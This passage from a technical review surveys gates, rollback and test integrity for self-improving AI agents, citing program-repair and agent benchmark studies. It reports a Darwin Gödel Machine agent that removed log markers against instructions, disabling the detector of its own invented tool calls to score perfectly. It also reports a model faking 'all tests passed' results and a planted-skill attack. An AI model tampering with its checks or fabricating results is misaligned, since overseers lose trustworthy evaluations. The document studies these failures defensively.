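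A different approach limits what the proposer could ever produce. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study the reachable family, which is every predictor an agent could arrive at through its own edits. They measure the family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way. For example, polynomials of degree $d$ can match any labelling of $d+1$ points on a line, so an agent that keeps raising the degree can eventually fit any finite test set, whatever the true pattern is.

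Their main theorem is that the usual guarantees of learning from a finite sample, which hold for every possible distribution of tasks, survive self-modification if and only if the reachable family has bounded capacity. An agent with unbounded capacity may still learn well on a particular problem, but these guarantees no longer apply.

The bound also implies that a gate can reuse its tests if the family of policies is small enough compared with the test set. With high probability, the measured score of every policy in the family is then close to its true score. This holds however many edits the proposer tries and however it uses the verdicts, because the bound covers every policy it can reach. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept an edit only if it stays within a fixed family and improves the validation result by more than twice the possible measurement error, plus a margin. The family and thresholds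 must be fixed before anyone looks at the test results, and the gate must stay fixed too, since an agent that could loosen the cap would undo the guarantee.

This favours narrow edit languages like Kintsugi's over free-form code, but the numbers are sobering. Suppose a policy contains 20 rules, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, which gives at most $10^{60}$ policies. For a finite family of $N$ policies, a standard bound on the measurement error with $n$ independent tasks and 95% confidence is

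$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}.$$

With ALFWorld's 134 games, the bound is about 73 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to five points would take about 28,000 tasks. The bound allows for a proposer that finds the worst possible policy in the family, and real proposers are less effective at exploiting a test set. Even so, a short list of operations does not justify reusing a small bank of tasks indefinitely.

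All these results assume that the tasks come from a fixed distribution. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that an agent's edits can change the tasks it later faces. For example, a help desk that gets better at refunds may attract harder refund requests. Sengupta builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine's budget and subtracts a penalty for this shift from the estimated gain. The penalty requires a bound on how much changes in the agent can shift the tasks, and Sengupta leaves open whether the overall error limit still holds.

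### How measurement error sets a ceiling

As an agent improves, the remaining gains shrink until they are no larger than the uncertainty in the tests. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out where this happens. Its gate estimates how much an edit gains on tasks the agent currently fails and how much it changes results on tasks the agent currently completes. It accepts the edit only if the gain exceeds the largest permitted change on the successful tasks plus the measurement error. The labels "failed" and "successful" describe the current agent, so the gate needs new reference data after each accepted edit. As with Wu and colleagues' budget, the error probabilities of the individual steps add up to a limit for the whole run.

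Suppose the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $Z$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails. No edit can gain more than $Z$ on those tasks. If $\delta$ now stands for the permitted average change on successful tasks and $e$ for the combined measurement error, the gate can accept an edit only while

$$Z > (1 - Z)\delta + e.$$

With $\delta$ at 5% and $e$ at 3%, this fails once the agent's failure rate drops below about 7.6%. From then on the gate must reject every edit, even one that would fix every remaining failure and break nothing.

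Part of this ceiling comes from the rule, which treats the full permitted change as if it were a loss. Cai and colleagues show that a gate which estimates each edit's actual losses can accept some improvements beyond the ceiling. But measurement error remains, and they prove that in the worst case the number of test runs must grow at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u$ is the distance from a perfect score. For their own method, the sufficient number of tasks and the sufficient number of runs per task each grow roughly as $1/u^2$, so the total number of runs grows roughly as $1/u^4$. Halving the distance could therefore take about 16 times as many runs.

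## Rollback and edits that interact

A gate that relies on limited tests will sometimes accept an edit that later proves harmful, so an agent that keeps changing needs a way to undo edits. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied four methods of revising an agent's harness to two starting harnesses and two sets of tasks, then ran each of the 16 resulting agents eight times on every task. All 16 solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, but they also each failed every attempt at some task that the original had solved at least once. Chance explains part of this, since an agent that solves a task once in eight attempts may well fail the next eight.

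### Snapshots and the audit log

Kintsugi saves a snapshot of the knowledge base before each trial, because the controller writes the candidate over the working file. The controller restores the snapshot if the gate rejects the candidate. If the gate accepts it, the new entry records the evidence behind it. Overwriting the file is acceptable here because nobody is using the agent during training. A system that people use constantly should test a separate copy and switch over only after acceptance, because a crash during a test could otherwise leave an untested policy in place.

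Cao and colleagues also log every proposal and whether it was kept, reverted after the tests, or refused by the applier. The executor reads the knowledge base but not the log, so a rejected rule cannot determine an action. Keeping the two separate takes more care when the executor is a language model, because the text of a rejected skill may still influence the model if it can read the log while it works.

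Lin and colleagues apply edits to their coding agent before testing them. Each edit is a separate git commit. After the next round of runs, the system compares the tasks each edit was supposed to fix or might break with the results, and reverts the edits that failed. It also keeps the best-scoring version so far. Testing edits after applying them avoids a separate round of tests, but a bad edit stays in place for a full round. The proposer also adds new edits immediately after a revert, so the system never tests the remaining edits by themselves.

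### Discarding, undoing and restoring

Suppose the gate accepts edits A, B, C and D to a policy, in that order, and then rejects E. Later, B turns out to be harmful.

| Operation | Edits left in the policy | Has the gate tested this combination? |
|---|---|---|
| Discard E | A, B, C, D | Yes |
| Undo B alone | A, C, D | No |
| Restore the version before B | A | Yes |

Discarding E is easy because no other edit relies on it. Rolling back to the version before B restores a known policy but loses C and D, even if both were good. Undoing B alone keeps them but creates a new policy that needs testing like any other candidate. A compromise is to restore the version with only A, then submit C and D to the gate again. Kintsugi's typed edits suit this because the log stores them in a form the applier can reapply.

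A rollback can restore only what the snapshot saved. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a version history for an agent's memory that lets a user ask in plain language to return to an earlier point. The system records every change in a permanent log and also saves complete copies of the memory, because loading a copy is faster than replaying the log, though it takes more storage. After the rollback, the agent must behave as if it had only the restored memory. For a policy, the equivalent snapshot would have to include the tools and settings that the rules depend on. Notes that the proposer wrote under a faulty policy also need attention, because they could lead it to repeat the mistake.

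### Why undoing one edit can fail

Later edits may depend on the one being rolled back. If C uses a predicate that B introduced, removing B leaves C referring to a predicate that no longer exists, which a check like Kintsugi's would catch. Other dependencies are harder to see. Suppose B is the overbroad rule that makes the household agent try to open tables, and D is a high-priority rule that works around it. Once B is removed, D is no longer needed but still overrides other rules.

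Dependencies between written skills can be harder still to trace. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues study an agent that solves command-line tasks with its accumulated skills in view. A language model then turns the records of those runs into new skills, so a flawed skill can shape later ones that never mention it. In one case, a skill for handling git conflicts led to two more in the next round, on merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original, the two later skills remained, and the agent kept failing four of the seven git-related test tasks.

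Of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. Shang and colleagues measured rollback two months later. They let an agent collect skills for five rounds without a gate and tested it on 50 tasks, with three attempts at each. The agent's success rate peaked in round 3, then fell as its library grew from 105 skills to 179.

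They tried two repairs on the final library. The first deleted eight harmful source skills, and the second also deleted all the descendants of those skills. Finding the descendants requires a record of which skills the model could see when it wrote each new one, which existing skill libraries don't keep.

| Skill library | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Round 3, the peak | 62.3% |
| Round 5 | 50.0% |
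| Round 5 without the harmful source skills | 51.7% |
| Round 5 without the sources and their descendants | 56.7% |

Deleting the sources recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost, and deleting both the sources and their descendants recovered 6.7. These figures are rough, because 1.7 points is two or three extra successes in 150 attempts, and the confidence intervals for individual rounds are about 30 points wide. Even the difference between the two repairs could be due to chance, although the git example shows that the mechanism is real.

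A system can record dependencies as they arise. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) defines the rollback of a faulty premise $p$ as the removal of $p$ and of its descendants,

$$\text{Desc}(p) = \{\, b : p \in J_b^* \,\},$$

where $J_b^*$ contains everything that a belief $b$ rests on, directly or indirectly. Independent beliefs stay, and a later repair step can restore some of the others in a corrected form. *MemTX* (2026) handles each kind of descendant differently. It revokes beliefs, and sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from the sources that remain. But it cannot repair a derivation that nobody recorded.

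An attacker can exploit missing records. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an attack in which an agent imitates a planted skill, saves the imitation under a new name and uses it on later tasks. Deleting the planted skill would leave the imitation in place.

### How irreversible is the damage?

Shang and colleagues call this contamination "structurally irreversible" and conclude that checks must come before a skill reaches the agent. Their results fit this description for deleting selected skills from a damaged library, but it is too strong as a general claim, because the skills are text and the weights of the model that reads them never change. Reloading the 105 skills from round 3 would restore the agent that scored 62.3%, apart from chance variation. It would also remove the 74 skills added since then, including any good ones. Shang and colleagues also compare their gate with stopping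 at the best round, which would leave the agent with the same 105 skills.

The 5.6 points that neither repair recovered may have more ordinary explanations. Shang and colleagues count any skill written while the source was in view as a descendant, so deleting descendants can remove sound skills along with flawed ones. Some harmful skills may also have gone undetected. A complete restore would avoid both problems.

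However, a rollback cannot undo what the agent has already done in the world. If a faulty policy led a service agent to pay refunds, the customers still have the money after the old policy is restored. *MemTX* calls for a compensating action where the tool allows one and otherwise logs the payment as a leaked effect. Other people and agents may also have relied on the agent's files and messages. Such harm is a stronger reason to check skills before they take effect than damage to the skill library, which a rollback can repair.

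### Edits that change each other's value

Sometimes no single edit is at fault. Let $M_0$ be the agent's score without edits A and B, $M_A$ and $M_B$ its scores with one of them, and $M_{AB}$ its score with both. Their interaction is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

$$I = (M_{AB} - M_0) - (M_A - M_0) - (M_B - M_0).$$

A negative value means that the edits are worth less together than their separate gains suggest, and a positive value means that they are worth more. Wang and colleagues separated the changes in eight evolved agents into two groups and installed each group alone in the original agent. Two of the agents show how different the results can be:

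| Tasks | Neither group | A only | B only | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking customer service | 27.4% | 34.4% | 32.0% | 32.6% | −6.4 |
| Command-line tasks | 69.9% | 69.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% | +5.4 |

In the banking case, groups A and B each raise the score alone, but adding B to A lowers it. A gate that tests each edit on top of the previously accepted ones can detect this, because it tests B on a policy that already contains A. A system that tests both against the original and then merges them would miss it. In the command-line case, A and B each lower the score alone but together raise it by 2.7 points. A gate that tests one edit at a time would reject both and never test the combination. Scores varied by several points from one pass through the tasks to the next, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

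Edits can also interfere by duplicating each other's work. When Lin and colleagues installed parts of their evolved harness one at a time, long-term memory, new tools and new control code added 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points. These gains sum to 11.1 points, but the full harness, which also had a new system prompt, gained only 7.3. The memory, the control code and the prompt all led the agent to check its work before finishing, so on long tasks it wasted turns on repeated checks. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 63.3% of the time with only the memory added, compared with 53.3% with the full harness.

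### Six reminders

Testing each edit on top of the last one reveals a conflict only if the damage is large enough to detect. In *HarnessX*, the edit in each of rounds 2 to 6 added a rule reminding a telecom customer service agent to do something. The agent's score rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as the newer rules began to conflict with the older ones.

In round 7 the proposer suggested a sixth reminder. The Critic, the model role that reviews edits, pointed out that the previous five edits had also been reminders. It approved the edit anyway, because most of the earlier predictions had come true and the system had recorded no regressions. The edit also passed the seesaw constraint, but the score fell by 14 points to 80.7%. The agent had recovered by round 9, after an edit replaced all the reminders.

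Chen and colleagues attribute the miss to the gate's two-attempt rule, under which one success is enough. If the agent succeeds on a single attempt with probability $p$, the task counts as solved with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^2.$$

If three edits in a row each lower $p$ by 0.2, from 0.9 to 0.3, the chance that the task counts as solved falls from 99% to 91%, then to 75%, then to 51%. The first edit lowers that chance by eight points and the third by 24, although both reduce the success rate of a single attempt by the same amount. A gradual decline can therefore look like a sudden drop caused by the last edit.

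This cannot be the whole explanation, because the score used the same two-attempt rule. When the score fell from 100% to 94.7%, some tasks must already have failed twice. A gate that compared each candidate with the best earlier version, as well as with the incumbent, could have detected the drop by round 6. Every accepted edit in HarnessX has a rollback target, so restoring the version from round 4 was also possible.

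Scores fell further on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. A single harness for GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and fell to 49.5% by the end of round 15, although the gate was in force throughout. Restoring the round 4 version would have recovered the 24 points, but that version scored no higher than the original harness.

### Choosing edits as a set

One remedy is to choose among edits by their joint performance. Shang and colleagues' system first checks each skill separately and holds those that pass in a waiting pool. A second gate then builds the set that the agent will use. Let $f(H)$ be the success rate with the set of skills $H$. Starting from an empty set, the gate looks for the skill $s$ with the largest marginal gain,

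$$f(H \cup \{s\}) - f(H),$$

and adds it only if the gain is positive. It repeats this until no remaining skill helps.

Suppose the agent solves 46% of tasks without new skills, 52% with A alone, 51% with B alone and 49% with C alone. The gate picks A first. If the agent then solves 48% with A and B but 54% with A and C, the gate adds C. If adding B to A and C also lowers the score, the gate leaves B out, even though B scored higher than C when each was tested alone.

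When the researchers removed this second gate and admitted every skill that had passed when tested alone, the final library had 58 skills instead of 37, and success fell from 72% to 64%. The same method might have helped the telecom agent, because choosing again from all the reminders could have removed the ones that conflicted.

The method misses skills that help only in combination. If A and B each lower the score alone, as in Wang and colleagues' command-line case, the gate never adds the first one. The estimates are also noisy. Each comes from three runs on 14 tasks, so a single success changes it by 2.4 points, and picking the largest gain tends to select an overestimate (the optimizer's curse). Following the procedure strictly, by testing every remaining candidate at each step, could take 105 joint tests after the first choice if there are 15 candidates. Shang and colleagues allow for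 at most 14, which is enough only if the gate fixes the order in advance and tries each skill once.

### Requiring a way back before acceptance

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit to an agent's harness only if the edit does its job and comes with a procedure that demonstrably reverses it. For example, if an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the system must save the 30 beforehand, because the edited settings contain only the 60. If no limit existed before the edit, the correct reversal is to delete the setting.

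Let $s$ be the state of the harness, $m$ the edit, $w$ a program that saves information before the edit, and $u$ the undo program. The recovered state is

$$\hat{s} = u\big(m(s),\, w(s),\, R_m(s)\big),$$

where $R_m(s)$ is a receipt for anything the edit created, such as a network connection that the undo program must close. The verifier checks that $\hat{s}$ matches $s$ in every part the edit was supposed to affect and that nothing else has changed. It also tracks for itself what the edit touched, so a proposal cannot pass by leaving an effect out of its declaration.

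The undo program has to work in states other than the one the model wrote it for. In the main experiment, it had to succeed in all ten development states and in at least 19 of the 20 hidden states in each of two groups. One group resembled the development states, and the other differed in structure, for example by having unfamiliar settings or a network port already in use.

The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote one edit for each of 600 tasks. Of these edits, 478 worked, but 197 of those (41%) failed the recovery test. All 96 successful edits to simple settings were recoverable, compared with only one of 76 edits to middleware, the code that processes what passes between parts of an agent. Middleware runs in a fixed order, so an undo program has to restore each piece to its former position.

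The model then had up to four attempts to repair each faulty undo program, while the edit stayed the same. Sah and colleagues varied the feedback and the list of operations that the undo program could use. Coarse feedback named the affected part and the type of error, while detailed feedback also gave the exact location and the remaining differences.

| Feedback | Repaired with the original operations | Repaired with the extended operations |
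|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0 of 197 | 180 of 197 |
| Detailed | 38 of 197 | 167 of 197 |

The original operations covered settings, prompts, tools and routing, but not middleware, files or network connections. A separate program that built reversals mechanically could repair only 48 of the 197 failures with the original operations, compared with 191 with the extended list. More attempts could not make up for the missing operations. With the extended list and coarse feedback, 461 of the 478 working edits became recoverable. Detailed feedback reduced the number of repairs when the extended list was available, but a smaller experiment with another model did not reproduce this effect.

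A simpler method did better in a direct comparison. For 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues applied an edit, then made a valid change, and then tried to undo only the first edit.

| Method | Successes when the later change was elsewhere | Successes when it was in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values the edit touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
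| Run EvoUndo's undo program | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the full snapshot always failed because it also erased the later change. EvoUndo never succeeded where restoring the touched values failed, so saving the old entries should be enough for a policy in a single text file, like Kintsugi's. An undo program may be more useful for things that a system cannot copy back, such as open connections, but the experiment does not show an advantage there.

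The recovery test also covers only the modelled state of the harness, which excludes outside services. It doesn't check whether later edits still make sense after the undo. For example, undoing an edit may return the time limit to 30 seconds while a skill written after that edit still includes instructions to start jobs that take 50 seconds.

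## What the gate guarantees and what it cannot see

A rollback repairs harm only after somebody notices it. Until then, people have to rely on what the gate's acceptance of an edit implies. Cao and colleagues set this out for Kintsugi in three propositions, which claim little and so need proofs of only a few lines each.

### Three short proofs

Let $K_t$ be the policy before edit $\Delta_t$, and $K_{t+1}$ the policy after the gate's decision. The proposition on types is that a well-formed knowledge base stays well formed. With $\mathcal{K}$ again the set of well-formed knowledge bases and $\bot$ a rejection by the applier,

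$$K_t \in \mathcal{K} \ \text{ and } \ \text{Apply}(K_t, \Delta_t) = K' \neq \bot \quad \Rightarrow \quad K' \in \mathcal{K}.$$

The applier returns a candidate only after checking the layer, the operation, the payload and every reference that the edit introduces or changes. All other entries were well formed before the edit and have not changed, so the applier can safely skip them when an edit adds something. If an edit could delete a predicate or change its arguments, rules elsewhere in the file could stop working, so the applier would also have to recheck every entry that refers to that predicate.

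The proposition on protected success covers accepted edits. If $P_t$ is the protected bank declared for edit $\Delta_t$, then

$$M_{P_t}(K_{t+1}) \geq M_{P_t}(K_t).$$

The proposition that no accepted edit lowers the measured score is true because the gate rejects any edit that does. It restates a condition for acceptance and adds no further evidence that the policy is good. If an agent's results vary from run to run, the proposition holds for the measured scores but not necessarily for the true ones.

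The remaining proposition is that a rejected edit leaves the policy unchanged, $K_{t+1} = K_t$. This follows from the update rule, which keeps the old policy whenever the applier or the verifier rejects the new one. In the running system, it also depends on the controller restoring its snapshot. The proposition covers only the agent's behavior, not what the proposer learns from the rejection.

The results on types and on rejected edits hold whatever tasks the designers choose. The result on protected success depends entirely on the bank.

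### Why step-by-step protection may not add up

The bank in the inequality carries the index $t$ because each edit can come with its own. Suppose there are three tasks, A, B and C, and the agent starts out solving only A. The gate then receives four edits:

| Edit | Focused task | Protected task | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A | A and B |
| 2 | C | B | A and B | B and C |
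| 3 | A | C | B and C | A and C |
| 4 | B | A | A and C | A and B |

Each edit repairs its focused task and keeps its protected task working, so the gate accepts all four. But edit 2 breaks task A, which edit 1 preserved. After edit 4, the agent solves the same tasks it solved after edit 1. Edits 2 to 4 could therefore repeat forever, with the gate recording an improvement each time.

Protecting all three tasks throughout would not stop this, because Kintsugi's rule compares the total number of protected tasks solved. Edits 2, 3 and 4 each leave the agent solving two of the three tasks, so the total never falls.

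Two conditions together prevent the cycle. The bank may grow but never lose a task, and no task in it may get worse. Writing $s_K(x)$ for the result of policy $K$ on task $x$, these conditions are

$$P_t \subseteq P_{t+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{K_{t+1}}(x) \geq s_{K_t}(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in P_t.$$

A task that enters the bank at edit $r$ belongs to every later bank, so the inequalities link up:

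$$s_{K_r}(x) \leq s_{K_{r+1}}(x) \leq s_{K_{r+2}}(x) \leq \dots$$

Once the task is solved, it stays solved. To extend this guarantee to new repairs, the gate must also add each focused task to the bank when an edit fixes it. In the example, task A would be in the bank from the start, and the gate would reject edit 2.

Kintsugi's ALFWorld rounds met these conditions in practice, because the verifier re-ran every game and the agent lost none that it had won. The robot tests met them only in part, because a fresh starting arrangement has no earlier result to preserve. It can reveal damage that a fixed set misses, but it cannot extend the chain. If somebody corrects an outdated test, the guarantee for that task starts again from the corrected version.

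### What lies outside the bank

Even an unbroken chain covers only the listed tasks. When GPT-4o built its ALFWorld policy, every verifier call used all 134 test games, and the final score was computed on the same games. That left no unseen games on which to test the policy. Cao and colleagues therefore describe the perfect score as closure on a declared bank, not open-ended generalisation.

Other experiments give some reassurance that the policies don't rely on memorized layouts. A policy could in principle win known games by storing where the objects are, and Kintsugi's knowledge base does hold hints about where each type of object is likely to be. When Cao and colleagues deleted these hints from a finished policy, it still won all 48 games in that test. On Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, their policy succeeded in 2,466 of 2,500 runs on the training arrangements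 and 2,458 of 2,500 on new ones. The tasks themselves were the same, so the result is only weak evidence of how the policy would do on new kinds of task.

A test can also contain the wrong expected answer, in which case the gate rejects good edits and may accept bad ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies of how researchers judge changes to software. In one study, automatically generated tests rejected 16 of 257 patches previously labelled correct. The labels were wrong in ten of those cases and the tests were wrong in the other six. In another study, researchers wrote stricter tests for 500 software problems and found that the new tests for 53 of them checked for incidental details of the developers' own solution, so a correct patch written differently would have failed.

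The program that interprets test logs can also be wrong. When researchers fixed the one used for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 79 recorded outcomes changed even though the patches and tests stayed the same.

Kintsugi's tests largely do not check perception and movement, the layers beneath the policy. The robot experiments read object positions directly from the simulator. On a real robot, a camera system might report a closed cabinet as open. The rule for opening cabinets would not fire, and the agent would push its cup against the door, although nothing in the policy is wrong. If such errors occurred during training, the proposer might add a rule to work around them, and the gate could well accept it because results on the focused tasks improved. The rule would stay in the policy even after someone fixed the camera. Cao and colleagues recommend repairing the perception layer in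 such cases, but a success rate alone does not show which layer is at fault.

Faults in a robot's movement can persist through many edits. In one simulated kitchen, a robot had to open a cabinet door. After 38 attempted edits, it still succeeded in at most two of 20 runs, because the motor controller could not produce the necessary movement.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

Program repair has the longest record of accepting changes on the basis of tests alone. Weimer and colleagues' method grew into GenProg, whose developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-ran the patches and found that only two of the 105 defects had a correct patch.

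Part of the problem was that some acceptance scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code and ignored what it printed. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the original tests.

Most of the patches that did pass were wrong for a different reason. Of 110 such patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or inserting an early exit. Deletion makes the symptom disappear, and the other tests still pass if they rarely use the deleted code. Some of these patches removed safety checks, which opened security holes. Qi and colleagues then built a system that can only delete code, and it found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg.

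They also corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on those defects. It produced no patches. The better tests kept out the wrong patches but did not help GenProg find correct ones.

Researchers call a patch of this kind overfitting, which *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) defines as passing all the developers' tests without being a good general solution. The problem also appeared beyond GenProg and C. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) manually examined 84 test-passing patches from three systems and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect.

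Language models write much better patches, but some that pass the tests are still wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) studied 877 patches from three systems that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Newly generated tests showed that 260 of them behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong, four right and 51 unclear, and estimated from this that 11.0% of all the passing patches were wrong. That estimate counts none of the unclear patches as wrong, and counting all of them would raise it to about 31%.

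A newer model does not seem to have closed the gap. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the same 500 problems, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. A language model then audited each passing patch by trying to write a test that the patch failed and the developers' fix passed. Patches for 58.2% of the 500 problems passed both the hidden tests and the audit, so nearly a third of the patches that passed the hidden tests differed detectably from the developers' fix. Some of those differences may be harmless, as the four correct patches in the 2025 study suggest, and the auditor may have missed other faults.

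So the share of test-passing changes that are right has risen from a small minority to probably more than two thirds. A passed test is now fairly good evidence that a single patch is right, but at that rate an agent that accepts dozens of edits in a row would still accept several wrong ones. Rates for policy edits may differ, because software tests usually check only some of what a program should do, whereas ALFWorld's own check shows whether the agent has reached its goal. A customer service agent is closer to the software case, since no simple check can show that it handled a complaint well.

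### Meeting the test without serving its purpose

A proposer that can see its test results tends to fix whatever the tests measure. Wu, Feng and colleagues review an experiment in which models wrote patches for 449 software tasks, then revised them using the results of generated tests. The experimenters checked the outcome against tests the models had not seen.

| Model | Stage | Pass the visible tests | Of these, fail the hidden tests |
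|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision increased the number of patches that passed the visible tests by 22 for each model. The number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o. Revision helped, but more than half of the gain on the visible tests did not carry over to the hidden tests.

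*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming problems. The system uses tests instead of Schmidhuber's proofs because even an extra tool may confuse such an agent, depending on how its underlying model was trained. The agent, which is the proposer here, also changed how its own behaviour was recorded.

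In a side experiment, the system had to fix a fault in its underlying language model. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever a real tool ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The score ran from 0 to 2.

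One version of the agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers to the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the model still invented tool calls. Another version made real progress and scored 1.67, so a gate that selects the highest score would have selected the version that had disabled the detector.

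The offending edit replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool call. A search that keeps whatever scores well will keep such an edit, regardless of why it was made. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agent, and they report that this kind of misuse was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them was not enough here because the functions relied on evidence from code that the agent could change.

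### Keeping the proposer away from the test

The basic protection is to deny the proposer write access to the tests, the scoring code, the gate, and anything that produces the evidence for a score. In Kintsugi's restricted workspace, the model can write only to the knowledge base and its notes. It can read copies of the applier, the verifier and the code that connects the agent to the game. It has no access to finished knowledge bases or results from earlier runs, so it cannot copy an old solution.

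The score comes from the game, which reports whether the agent has won, and no entry in the knowledge base can alter that report. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiment lacked this separation, and so did some early tests of program repair. According to Wu, Feng and colleagues, one set of defects was in the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped run the checks on its own output. A patch could therefore affect both the program and the checks on it.

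Software benchmarks now guard against more ordinary interference. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging tools for coding agents, restores all test files to their original state before grading, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. It also removes the project's history from the agent's copy, because that history might contain the developers' fix.

Kintsugi's workspace protects the tests from changes but does not hide them. The proposer reads sampled traces of the games its policy failed, and the verifier uses those same games to decide whether to accept the next edit. The proposer needs some failures to diagnose, but a designer could split the tasks into a visible set for diagnosis and a hidden set for acceptance. Because the proposer can also adapt to the verifier's decisions, a fair final measurement needs tasks whose results stay hidden until editing ends.

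A wrong edit can pass even hidden tests if the model that proposed it also wrote the tests, because the model may have misread the task in the same way both times.

Zhang and colleagues do not let agents change the process that selects which agents to modify further, and they suggest adding an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. They would also like future versions to improve the selection process. That could make the search more efficient, but the scoring and the power to halt would have to stay outside the agent's control, or the agent could again raise its score by changing how it is measured.

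### Claims that need a proof or a person

A finite bank of regression tests can support the claim that the agent still handles those 200 requests, but it cannot establish that the agent never reveals one customer's data to another, because that claim covers every possible request. That requires a proof or an exhaustive check, both of which are feasible when the policy language is small. For instance, *VEPA*'s search for conflicting rules covers every event that its rules can describe, and Kintsugi's result on types covers every edit the applier lets through.

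Ma and colleagues' method for proving ordinary code correct starts with a formal specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. In one of their examples, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the limits of the plot from a simplified outline. The specification requires that every point lie within the limits and that each of the four limits touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program that always set very wide limits would satisfy the specification. A proof checker then confirms that the new code meets both conditions for every possible set of points.

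Choosing the conditions is the hard part. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the problems when given a correct specification, compared with 85% without one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones were accurate about the functions they covered but left out others that the repair also had to get right. The proofs also depend on assumptions about the surrounding code that Ma and colleagues tested but did not prove.

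A wrong specification therefore causes much the same trouble as a wrong test, and no proof can establish that a specification matches what people wanted. Somebody has to judge that, and also whether the protected bank resembles the conditions in which the agent will work. Cao and colleagues call for human review before any real-world use.

Reviewers are fallible too. In one study that Wu, Feng and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, and all five matched for only 118 patches. Review is easier when the change is small and readable. The rule for opening cabinets has four conditions and one action, and a reviewer can see at once that it would open any cabinet the agent has to put something in. ALFWorld's games do not test whether some cabinets in a real home should stay shut.

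## Gated and ungated self-revision compared

With GPT-5.5 as the proposer, Kintsugi started from a policy that won none of the 134 ALFWorld test games. Three rounds of gated edits added eight, two and three rules, raising the policy's wins to 41, then 59, then all 134. Cao and colleagues froze the finished policy and ran it five times, and it won every game each time. But Kintsugi also has a strong proposer, a typed policy file and a hand-built executor, so isolating the gate's contribution requires running the same system without it.

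### Kintsugi's scores

Cao and colleagues also built policies for two other text environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. In TextCraft, a game modelled on Minecraft, it must gather materials and combine them according to recipes. Kintsugi made a fully correct purchase in 52 of 100 WebShop sessions, with an average score of 0.74 out of 1 across all sessions. In TextCraft, it crafted all 100 items.

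*Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest competitor, Dual Memory. GPT-4o chooses each action, guided by plans from earlier successful runs, while small programs block actions likely to fail. Dual Memory won 94.8% of the ALFWorld games, bought the right product in 51% of sessions and crafted 94 of the 100 items. Kintsugi therefore leads by seven games, one shopping session and six items.

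The margin in WebShop may be small because the shop's search can rank the right product low and the visible summary can omit the attribute that decides whether it fits. A new rule cannot supply information that the agent never sees. Household chores and recipes suit Kintsugi better because the same few sequences of steps solve most of those tasks.

On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, Kintsugi succeeded 98.3% of the time from new starting arrangements, almost as often as from those it had trained on. Results on individual tasks shifted slightly in both directions. Successes fell from 43 in 50 to 40 for sweeping an object into place, the weakest task, and rose from 43 to 46 for pressing a button behind a wall. Kintsugi also solved 1,997 of 2,000 problems in Predicators, a set of simulated planning tasks, and succeeded in 68 of 75 runs in RoboSuite, the simulator whose tasks involve nuts, boxes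 and hanging a tool. Five of the seven failures were in the tool-hanging task.

### Reading the knowledge base or running it

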